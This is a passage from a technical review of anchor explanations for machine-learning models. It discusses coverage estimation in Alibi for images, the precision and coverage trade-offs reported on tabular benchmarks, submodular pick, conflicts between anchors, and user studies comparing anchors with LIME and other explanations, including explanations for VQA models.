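Alibi's procedure agrees with the formula. According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image module*, a reference page for the code, the sampler represents each copy as a row of 1s and 0s, one for each superpixel. By default, Alibi estimates coverage from 10,000 such rows rather than computing it exactly. For three superpixels at p = 0.5, about 1,250 rows should have a 1 in all three positions, and the reported coverage should fall between 0.118 and 0.132 in about 95 per cent of runs. At p = 0.8, about 80 rows should match.

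Seldon's pages describe p both as the probability of hiding each superpixel and as the fraction of superpixels that the software changes. The formula depends on the first description. If the software always hid exactly eight of 15 superpixels, an anchor of three would have a coverage of 0.077, so a user can tell from the reported coverage which description applies.

This estimate is unreliable for very long anchors. An anchor that fixes all 15 superpixels has a true coverage of 1 in 32,768 at the default setting. In about three runs out of four, none of the 10,000 rows would match it, and the estimate would be exactly 0 even though the original photograph satisfies the anchor.

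For a given probability p of replacing each region, an image anchor's coverage depends only on how many regions it contains, so it doesn't measure the share of real photographs the rule applies to. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the coverage of the same three-region anchor about 16 times smaller.

Coverage is even less useful with the image method that Ribeiro and colleagues described in 2018. The method replaces everything outside the anchor with a second photograph, which corresponds to p = 1. Every anchor except the empty one then has a coverage of 0.

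Dividing the photograph into more superpixels also lowers coverage. If an anchor fills a share s of a photograph with n equal superpixels, it contains sn of them, and its coverage is (1 − p)<sup>sn</sup>. The table shows this for an anchor that fills the same fifth of the photograph, with p = 0.5.

| Superpixels in the photograph | Superpixels in the anchor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0.125 |
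| 30 | 6 | 0.016 |
| 60 | 12 | 0.0002 |

With 60 superpixels, lowering p to 0.16 would restore the coverage of 0.125. But each copy would then show, on average, 84 per cent of the superpixels outside the anchor instead of half, which would probably make the label much easier to keep. So coverage figures for images are comparable only when the segmentation and p are the same, and even then they only rank anchors by length.

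### The trade-off measured on tables

For tabular data, researchers can measure coverage as a share of real cases, such as people or loans. All the available measurements of the trade-off come from tabular data.

*ReasonX* (2026), which introduces a different rule-based explainer, reports results for the original anchor software with three thresholds. The model uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the figures are averages over 100 people.

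| Threshold | Precision | Coverage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 1.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.893 | 0.225 | 1.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.930 | 0.174 | 2.66 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 changed little, probably because many rules that passed the lower threshold also passed the higher one. Raising it to 0.95 added almost one condition to the average rule and reduced coverage by more than a fifth. At 0.90 and 0.95, average precision was slightly below the threshold.

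ReasonX's own rules, which it takes from a small decision tree trained to imitate the model, were more precise (0.964 to 0.988) and had much higher coverage (0.51 to 0.69). But ReasonX returned no rule for 8 to 30 per cent of the people, depending on the settings, because the tree's confidence was too low or its prediction differed from the model's. The anchor software returned a rule for everyone, so the averages cover different groups. The predictions for the people missing from ReasonX's averages are probably harder to explain.

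In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues plotted precision against coverage for two models, each made of 400 decision trees. One predicted income from census data, and the other predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, later or never. They varied the precision threshold for anchors. A LIME explanation has no rule for where it applies, so they assumed it covered every case within a chosen distance of the one being explained, and varied that distance. They computed the explanations on one set of cases and tested them on another.

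At every level of coverage, a single anchor was more precise than a single LIME explanation. The gap was wider for the hospital data, which has more features and for which distance was less informative. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions suited anchors, since both models behaved simply over a large part of their inputs.

### Simulated users

In their 2018 experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users with programs that mechanically apply an explanation to new cases. The anchor user predicts the model's output only when the rule applies. The naive LIME user applies LIME's weighted sum to every case, however different from the original. The tuned LIME user predicts only when the weighted sum gives a probability above a cut-off.

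The researchers chose this cut-off separately for each model so that the tuned user's precision matched the anchor user's. They chose it using the test cases themselves, which a real user could not do. The cut-offs ranged from 67 to 91 per cent. They found that limiting LIME by distance gave strictly worse results, so the 2016 curves probably understated what LIME could do.

All figures in the table are percentages. The models predicted income, whether a released prisoner would be rearrested, and whether a loan would go bad.

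| Data and model | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | Tuned LIME coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
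| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchors were precise on real cases as well as on altered copies, with average precision from 93.4 to 99.7 per cent. Two of the nine averages were just below 95 per cent, but this does not break the guarantee, which covers only altered copies. The trade-off was low coverage, from 1.1 to 28.6 per cent.

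The trade-off is most extreme for the neural network that predicts rearrests. For 1,000 former prisoners, an average anchor would let the user make about 11 predictions, and about ten would be right. The naive LIME user would make all 1,000 predictions and get 343 wrong.

Anchors had higher coverage than tuned LIME in four cases and lower coverage in five, so neither was clearly better on coverage. This result favours anchors in practice, because their users don't need a cut-off chosen using the test answers. But it also shows that, on the income data, a weighted sum contains enough information for precise predictions with high coverage, if the user has some way to know when to trust it.

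Coverage was highest for loan predictions, possibly because those models were simpler to describe. One anchor for the boosted trees predicted a bad loan from a single condition, a credit score of 649 or less. An anchor for a predicted rearrest used the person's sex, race, number of earlier convictions, marital status and type of crime.

### Anchors that are too specific

For one prediction on the income data, the anchor contained nine of the person's 12 features, leaving out only his type of employer, capital gains and working hours. He was a married man aged between 28 and 37 with a blue-collar job and a high school education, and the model gave a probability of 0.57 that he earned more than $50,000.

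Ribeiro and colleagues explain that the prediction lay close to a decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. Changing almost any of the man's features would have changed the label, so the rule had to fix nearly all of them. They add that predictions of very rare classes may also need long anchors, because when a model seldom outputs a label, random changes to the input usually lead to another label unless the rule prevents most of them.

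A nine-condition rule applies to few other people, and the user learns little from it except that the prediction is fragile. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases, because its weights at least show which features push the prediction in each direction. The user may still apply those weights to people they do not fit.

In an image, an anchor of this kind would include most of the photograph. If it contained 12 of 15 superpixels, it would look much like the original and would not help the user find the important parts. Listing the second most likely label might be more useful, especially if the two labels are closely related, such as "tabby" and "tiger cat".

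A probability near 0.5 does not always lead to a long anchor. Anchors depend only on the top label, so a model that gave "dog" a probability of 0.57 for every possible copy would get the empty rule. A long anchor also does not prove that a boundary is near, since a greedy search can add unnecessary conditions. Users can check by looking at the copies where shorter rules failed. Alibi stores examples of these along with the precision of each partial rule.

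### Choosing several anchors

A single anchor covers a small part of a model's behaviour, but a user can read several. Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with a procedure called submodular pick, which they had developed for LIME. It starts with anchors for many cases and selects K of them that together apply to as many cases as possible:

1. Choose the anchor that applies to the most cases.
2. Choose the anchor that applies to the most cases not yet covered.
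3. Repeat step 2 until there are K anchors.

The name refers to the objective, which is submodular. A set function is submodular if adding an item to a set never increases the function's value by more than adding the same item to a subset would. Coverage is submodular because the larger set may already cover some of the cases that the new anchor would add. For submodular objectives like this one, a standard theorem guarantees that step-by-step selection covers at least 63 per cent of what the best set of K anchors would cover.

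The selection can still miss the best set. Suppose there are ten cases and three anchors, which apply to cases 1 to 5, 6 to 10, and 3 to 8 respectively. The procedure takes the third anchor first because it applies to the most cases, six. Adding either of the other two brings the total to eight, although those two together would have covered all ten.

For the boosted trees that predicted rearrests, a randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8 per cent of the test cases on average, whereas ten chosen by submodular pick covered about 50 per cent. Ten anchors with average coverage could cover at most 48 per cent, even without overlap, so submodular pick must have chosen anchors with above-average coverage that also differed from each other. Anchors covered more cases than LIME at the same precision with submodular pick, but neither method had a clear advantage in coverage with random selection.

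Coverage was even higher in the 2016 results. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that the best two anchors covered 65 per cent of the inputs for the income model and 81 per cent for the hospital model. A short list like this describes the simpler parts of the model's behaviour. Cases near a decision boundary tend to have narrow anchors, which the procedure selects last, if at all.

Submodular pick doesn't carry over directly to image anchors, because a superpixel of one photograph has no counterpart in another. It is better suited to question anchors for a single photograph. A rule with "What" and a rule with "Where" would rarely apply to the same question, so their combined coverage would be nearly the sum of their separate coverages.

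### When anchors conflict

Users who collect several anchors may find that two of them apply to the same input but predict different outputs. For example, the model answered "white" to "What color is the wall?", but the anchor "What" predicts "dog" for that question. An anchor always applies to the input it explains, so the anchor generated for this question also applies and predicts "white".

Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts possible but unlikely, because anchors are precise and submodular pick favours sets with little overlap. The first reason can be made exact. Suppose anchors A and B predict different labels and both have a precision of at least τ under the same distribution D. The model outputs only one label for each input, so wherever both rules apply, at least one of them is wrong. Rule A is wrong on at most a share 1 − τ of the inputs it covers, and the same is true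 of B. The overlap is therefore limited:

$$P(A\wedge B)\le(1-\tau)\left(\mathrm{cov}(A)+\mathrm{cov}(B)\right)$$

For two anchors with coverages of 0.40 and 0.10 and a threshold τ of 0.95, the overlap is at most 0.025. That is a small share of all inputs, but it could be a quarter of those the narrower anchor covers. Raising τ to 0.98 lowers the limit to 0.01.

The limit does not hold when the two anchors come from different distributions. For example, the wall question was outside the distribution used to measure the precision of "What". A similar problem occurs with tables, where the software keeps the features named in the rule and takes the others from another row. It therefore tests two rules on different mixtures of real and artificial people.

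Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for conflicts between anchors by repeating the 2018 experiments with four models on each of the three datasets. They computed anchors for all the validation cases. For every pair of anchors that predicted different outputs, they used a logic solver to check whether any possible input could satisfy both rules. They found conflicts for all 12 combinations of model and dataset, in 0.25 to 9.38 per cent of the pairs.

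Potential conflicts are common in large collections of anchors, but these percentages don't measure how often users would meet one in practice. A pair counts even if the two rules overlap only for one very unusual combination of features. The solver excluded only simple contradictions, such as a length that is both equal to 17 and greater than 30, so some conflicts may involve people who could not exist.

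Siala and colleagues suggest that better models tend to have a smaller share of conflicting pairs. This fits the income and rearrest data, where logistic regression had the lowest test accuracy and the largest share, but not the loan data. There, logistic regression had the second-highest test accuracy but still the largest share, and the least accurate model had the smallest.

Wider rules may better explain the conflicts, because they have more opportunities to overlap. In the 2018 experiment, logistic regression had the widest anchors on all three datasets. If width is the cause, higher coverage makes conflicts more likely. When a conflict occurs, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user, investigating the case and possibly raising the precision threshold, which would make the rules narrower.

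## Whether anchors help people predict a model

The simulated users in the previous section applied every rule mechanically. Real people may misread a rule, forget it or use it where it doesn't apply, so testing whether anchors help them requires studies with people. The main measure in these studies is human precision, which is how often people's confident predictions of a model's output are correct.

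### The 2018 user study

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the VQA part, they used two photographs and a multiple-choice VQA system. The system had 1,000 possible answers, but the researchers limited it to the five it gave most often to generated questions so that students would not face a long list.

For each photograph, the students predicted the system's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation. Half saw a LIME explanation for the first photograph and an anchor for the second, and the other half saw the reverse. The researchers asked them to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. In the table, perceived coverage is the share of questions for which students made a prediction. The last two columns are calculated from the reported averages.

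| Photograph | Explanation | Human precision | Perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction | Right, out of 20 | Wrong, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| 1 | anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
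| 2 | anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 | 5.4 | 0.1 |

Students answered fewer questions with anchors than with no explanation, but their answers were right far more often. With LIME, they answered many more questions about the first photograph but were slightly less precise than with no explanation. LIME users made more correct predictions in total, about eight per photograph compared with five or six for anchor users, but anchor users made almost no mistakes.

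Anchor users were also faster. Part of the improvement over no explanation may come from practice, because the round without explanations always came first. Practice does not explain the difference from LIME, since students saw both kinds of explanation in the second round.

The same students also predicted the outputs of the income and rearrest models for ten people at a time, using anchors for one model and LIME for the other. After one explanation, human precision on the income data was 100 per cent with anchors and 68.3 per cent with LIME. On the rearrest data, it was 97.8 per cent with anchors and 98.1 per cent with LIME. A second anchor raised perceived coverage from 43.1 to 62.3 per cent on the income data and from 24.6 to 45.4 per cent on the rearrest data. But precision on the income data fell to 87.4 per cent, slightly below the 89.9 per cent with two LIME explanations.

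In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought anchors would make them more precise. The other two thought LIME would, but they had also been more precise with anchors.

The VQA results come from a very small sample. Only 13 students saw each combination of explanation and photograph, so the figure of 98.9 per cent represents about 71 predictions, all about one picture. Ribeiro and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 20 questions. If the questions came from the generator used to find the anchor, the rule should have been right for about 95 per cent of those it covered. The high human precision would then mainly show that students recognised when the rule applied. They might do worse on ordinary questions, such as the earlier one about the colour of the wall.

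The study did not include an image classifier, so it did not test whether anchors made of image regions help people.

### When people have to answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found much weaker effects. They tested anchors, LIME and three other kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were favourable, and the other predicted income from census data. The students took two tests:

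- In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
- In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, and predicted the output for an altered version. They then did this again with an explanation of the original prediction.

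The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after students saw the explanations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. It combines both tests.

| Data | Average accuracy before | Change with anchors | Change with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Income | 70.7% | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |

Only the improvement with LIME on the income data was statistically significant. The confidence intervals for anchors include both a ten-point gain in accuracy and a slight loss, so the study did not show that anchors are useless or that LIME is better. Anchors raised accuracy by 5.7 points in the counterfactual test and 0.9 points in the forward test, but neither change was significant.

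One reason for the different results is that Hase and Bansal's students had to answer every question, whereas students in the 2018 study could answer "I don't know". If the 2018 students had replaced each "I don't know" with a random guess among the five answers, their overall accuracy on the first photograph would have been about 43 per cent with an anchor, 47 per cent with LIME and 37 per cent with no explanation. On the second, it would have been about 42, 51 and 35 per cent. Accuracy would have been highest with LIME on both photographs, even though the students' confident predictions would not have changed.

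Hase and Bansal made people answer every time because a score that counts only confident predictions favours very narrow explanations. Allowing people to abstain is closer to how an anchor is meant to work, since an anchor makes no prediction for inputs outside its rule. Which design is fairer depends on whether people using the explanation in practice could decline to predict.

In one example, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed several other words, and the model classified it as negative. The anchor did not apply to the altered review, so it gave the students no basis for predicting the model's classification.

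*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) suggests that anchors help because if-then rules encourage people to use modus ponens, the inference that B is true if A is true and A implies B. This explanation is also limited, because people can use the inference only when the rule's condition holds. When it does not, the logical response is "I don't know", which Hase and Bansal did not allow.

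Unlike Ribeiro and colleagues, Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of inputs that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly, so students could not do well by guessing the true label. Students in the forward test also had to remember what they had learned from 16 explanations, whereas the 2018 VQA task involved one explanation and one photograph at a time.

The preference for anchors in the 2018 poll is weak evidence that they help people predict a model. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate student predictions of the model's output.

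Anchors got the lowest score of six displays in a larger study, but its questions were different. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) showed 438 people, most of them not experts, explanations of a model that recommended approving or rejecting loans. The average comprehension score was 23.0 for anchors and 41.2 for LIME. Two of the three types of question were about information that LIME shows directly and anchors don't: which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the model towards its decision. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether anchors help people predict a model's output for new cases, but it does show that they are a poor choice for people who want to compare the influence of individual features.

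### Other explanations of VQA models

No later study appears to have repeated the 2018 VQA experiment with anchors. Studies of other explanations for VQA models have had mixed results.

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested 280 crowd workers. Each worker saw the same question with 100 different photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

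The explanations were a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), maps of the model's attention to the picture and the question, and heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's gradients to show which parts of an image influenced its output. None of them made a statistically significant difference. But telling workers during training what the model had done raised their accuracy from 21.27 to 51.11 per cent when predicting its exact answer, and from 62.66 to 75.75 per cent when predicting whether it would be right.

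Workers learned from this feedback that the model often gave certain answers whatever the photograph showed, such as "no" to "Is it raining?". Always choosing the model's most common answer to each question would have predicted its answer correctly 31.43 per cent of the time, so workers with feedback must also have learned how its answers varied with the photographs.

This experiment is almost the reverse of the anchor study, which kept the photograph fixed and varied the question. A heat map shows where the model's evidence may be, but a person still has to work out the model's answer from it. An anchor states the answer and a condition under which to expect it again. This difference may explain why anchors helped and heat maps did not, but no study has compared them on the same task.

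In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) divided 90 people into six groups and asked them to predict whether a VQA system would answer correctly. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw attention maps, highlighted objects, written descriptions or combinations of these. All five explanation groups were more accurate overall than the group without explanations, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong.

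Attention to an irrelevant object may warn people that the answer will be wrong, but an attention map that looks sensible can lead them to expect a correct answer. When the system was wrong, people who rated an explanation as more helpful were less accurate.

A second study, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), tested whether people could learn which types of question a model was good at. Participants saw the model's answers to 100 questions and repeatedly ranked four question types (actions, attributes, objects and counting) by how well they thought the model handled them. For one model, the correlation between their final rankings and the model's true performance was 0.921 with attention maps and 0.611 without. For the other, it was 0.805 with the maps and 0.757 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.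 Each group had only ten people. The study did not examine whether the maps helped more when the model was wrong, so that finding comes from the first study alone.

### Tests with image regions

Only *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) has tested anchors for image classifiers with people, in one small study. It built anchors from whole objects instead of superpixels. Segment Anything finds the objects in a photograph, an image generator makes altered copies with some of them missing, and the usual search then finds the anchor.

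Eighteen graduate students saw photographs, each with the label given by the image model YOLOv8 and an explanation. The explanation was either an object anchor or a set of scores for the importance of each object. For each photograph, the students judged whether the model would give the same label to each of five altered versions. When they answered "yes", they were right 72.0 per cent of the time with anchors and 63.9 per cent with importance scores. They answered "yes" for 60.0 per cent of the images with anchors and 57.0 per cent with importance scores.

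This is modest evidence in favour of region anchors. The difference in precision would be about two standard errors if each explanation accounted for half of the 900 judgements and all the judgements were independent. But judgements by the same student or about the same photograph are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The study had no group without explanations, and its test images were made with the same kind of alteration as the copies used to find the anchors. The students also had no "I don't know" option. Some may have answered "yes" when part of the anchor was missing, which would help explain why their precision was well below the usual threshold of 95 per cent.

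An earlier study suggests that people benefit from seeing more than a sufficient region. Shitole and colleagues showed 60 students pairs of partly hidden photographs and asked which one the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. Students who saw a structured attention graph answered an average of 8.6 out of ten questions correctly. Those who saw heat maps averaged 5.4 with one method and 5.3 with another, barely better than guessing.

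The researchers compare the sufficient regions at the top of the graph to anchors, and they tested 20 more students with only these regions. These students scored significantly lower than those with the full graph. This makes sense, because the questions were about how the model's confidence falls as patches disappear, which only the full graph shows. When two pictures both lack part of a sufficient region, students cannot tell from that region alone which one the model is more confident about.

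Region explanations can also help people predict a classifier's output for new photographs, but the benefit depends on the task. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 465 people, who studied examples with explanations and then predicted the model's output for new photographs without explanations. The method selects internal features that are enough to reproduce a prediction, then finds image regions that switch those features off when blurred. It needs access to the model's internals, and its regions are closer to necessary regions than to anchors.

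| Task | Average accuracy without explanations | Average accuracy with VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68.2% | 85.3% |
| Otter or beaver | 89.0% | 98.1% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 85.7% | 83.8% |

The improvement over no explanation was statistically significant in the husky and wolf task, which was designed to test whether people could detect a bias in the model. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report significant improvements over two other explanation methods, but not over no explanation. For foxes, none of the explanations helped.

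*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) introduces a VQA model that selects a box on a scanned document and answers using only the contents of that box. The study tested whether the selected region contains enough information for a person by asking 17 people to answer questions using only the model's visual explanations. They found the correct answer 88 per cent of the time when the model had been right, but only 15 per cent of the time when it had been wrong.

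The explanations therefore helped people check individual answers, since a box without the necessary information is a sign that the answer may be wrong. But the study had no comparison group without explanations. It also didn't ask participants to predict the model's answers to new questions, and a box that shows where one answer came from may not show when the model would give that answer again.
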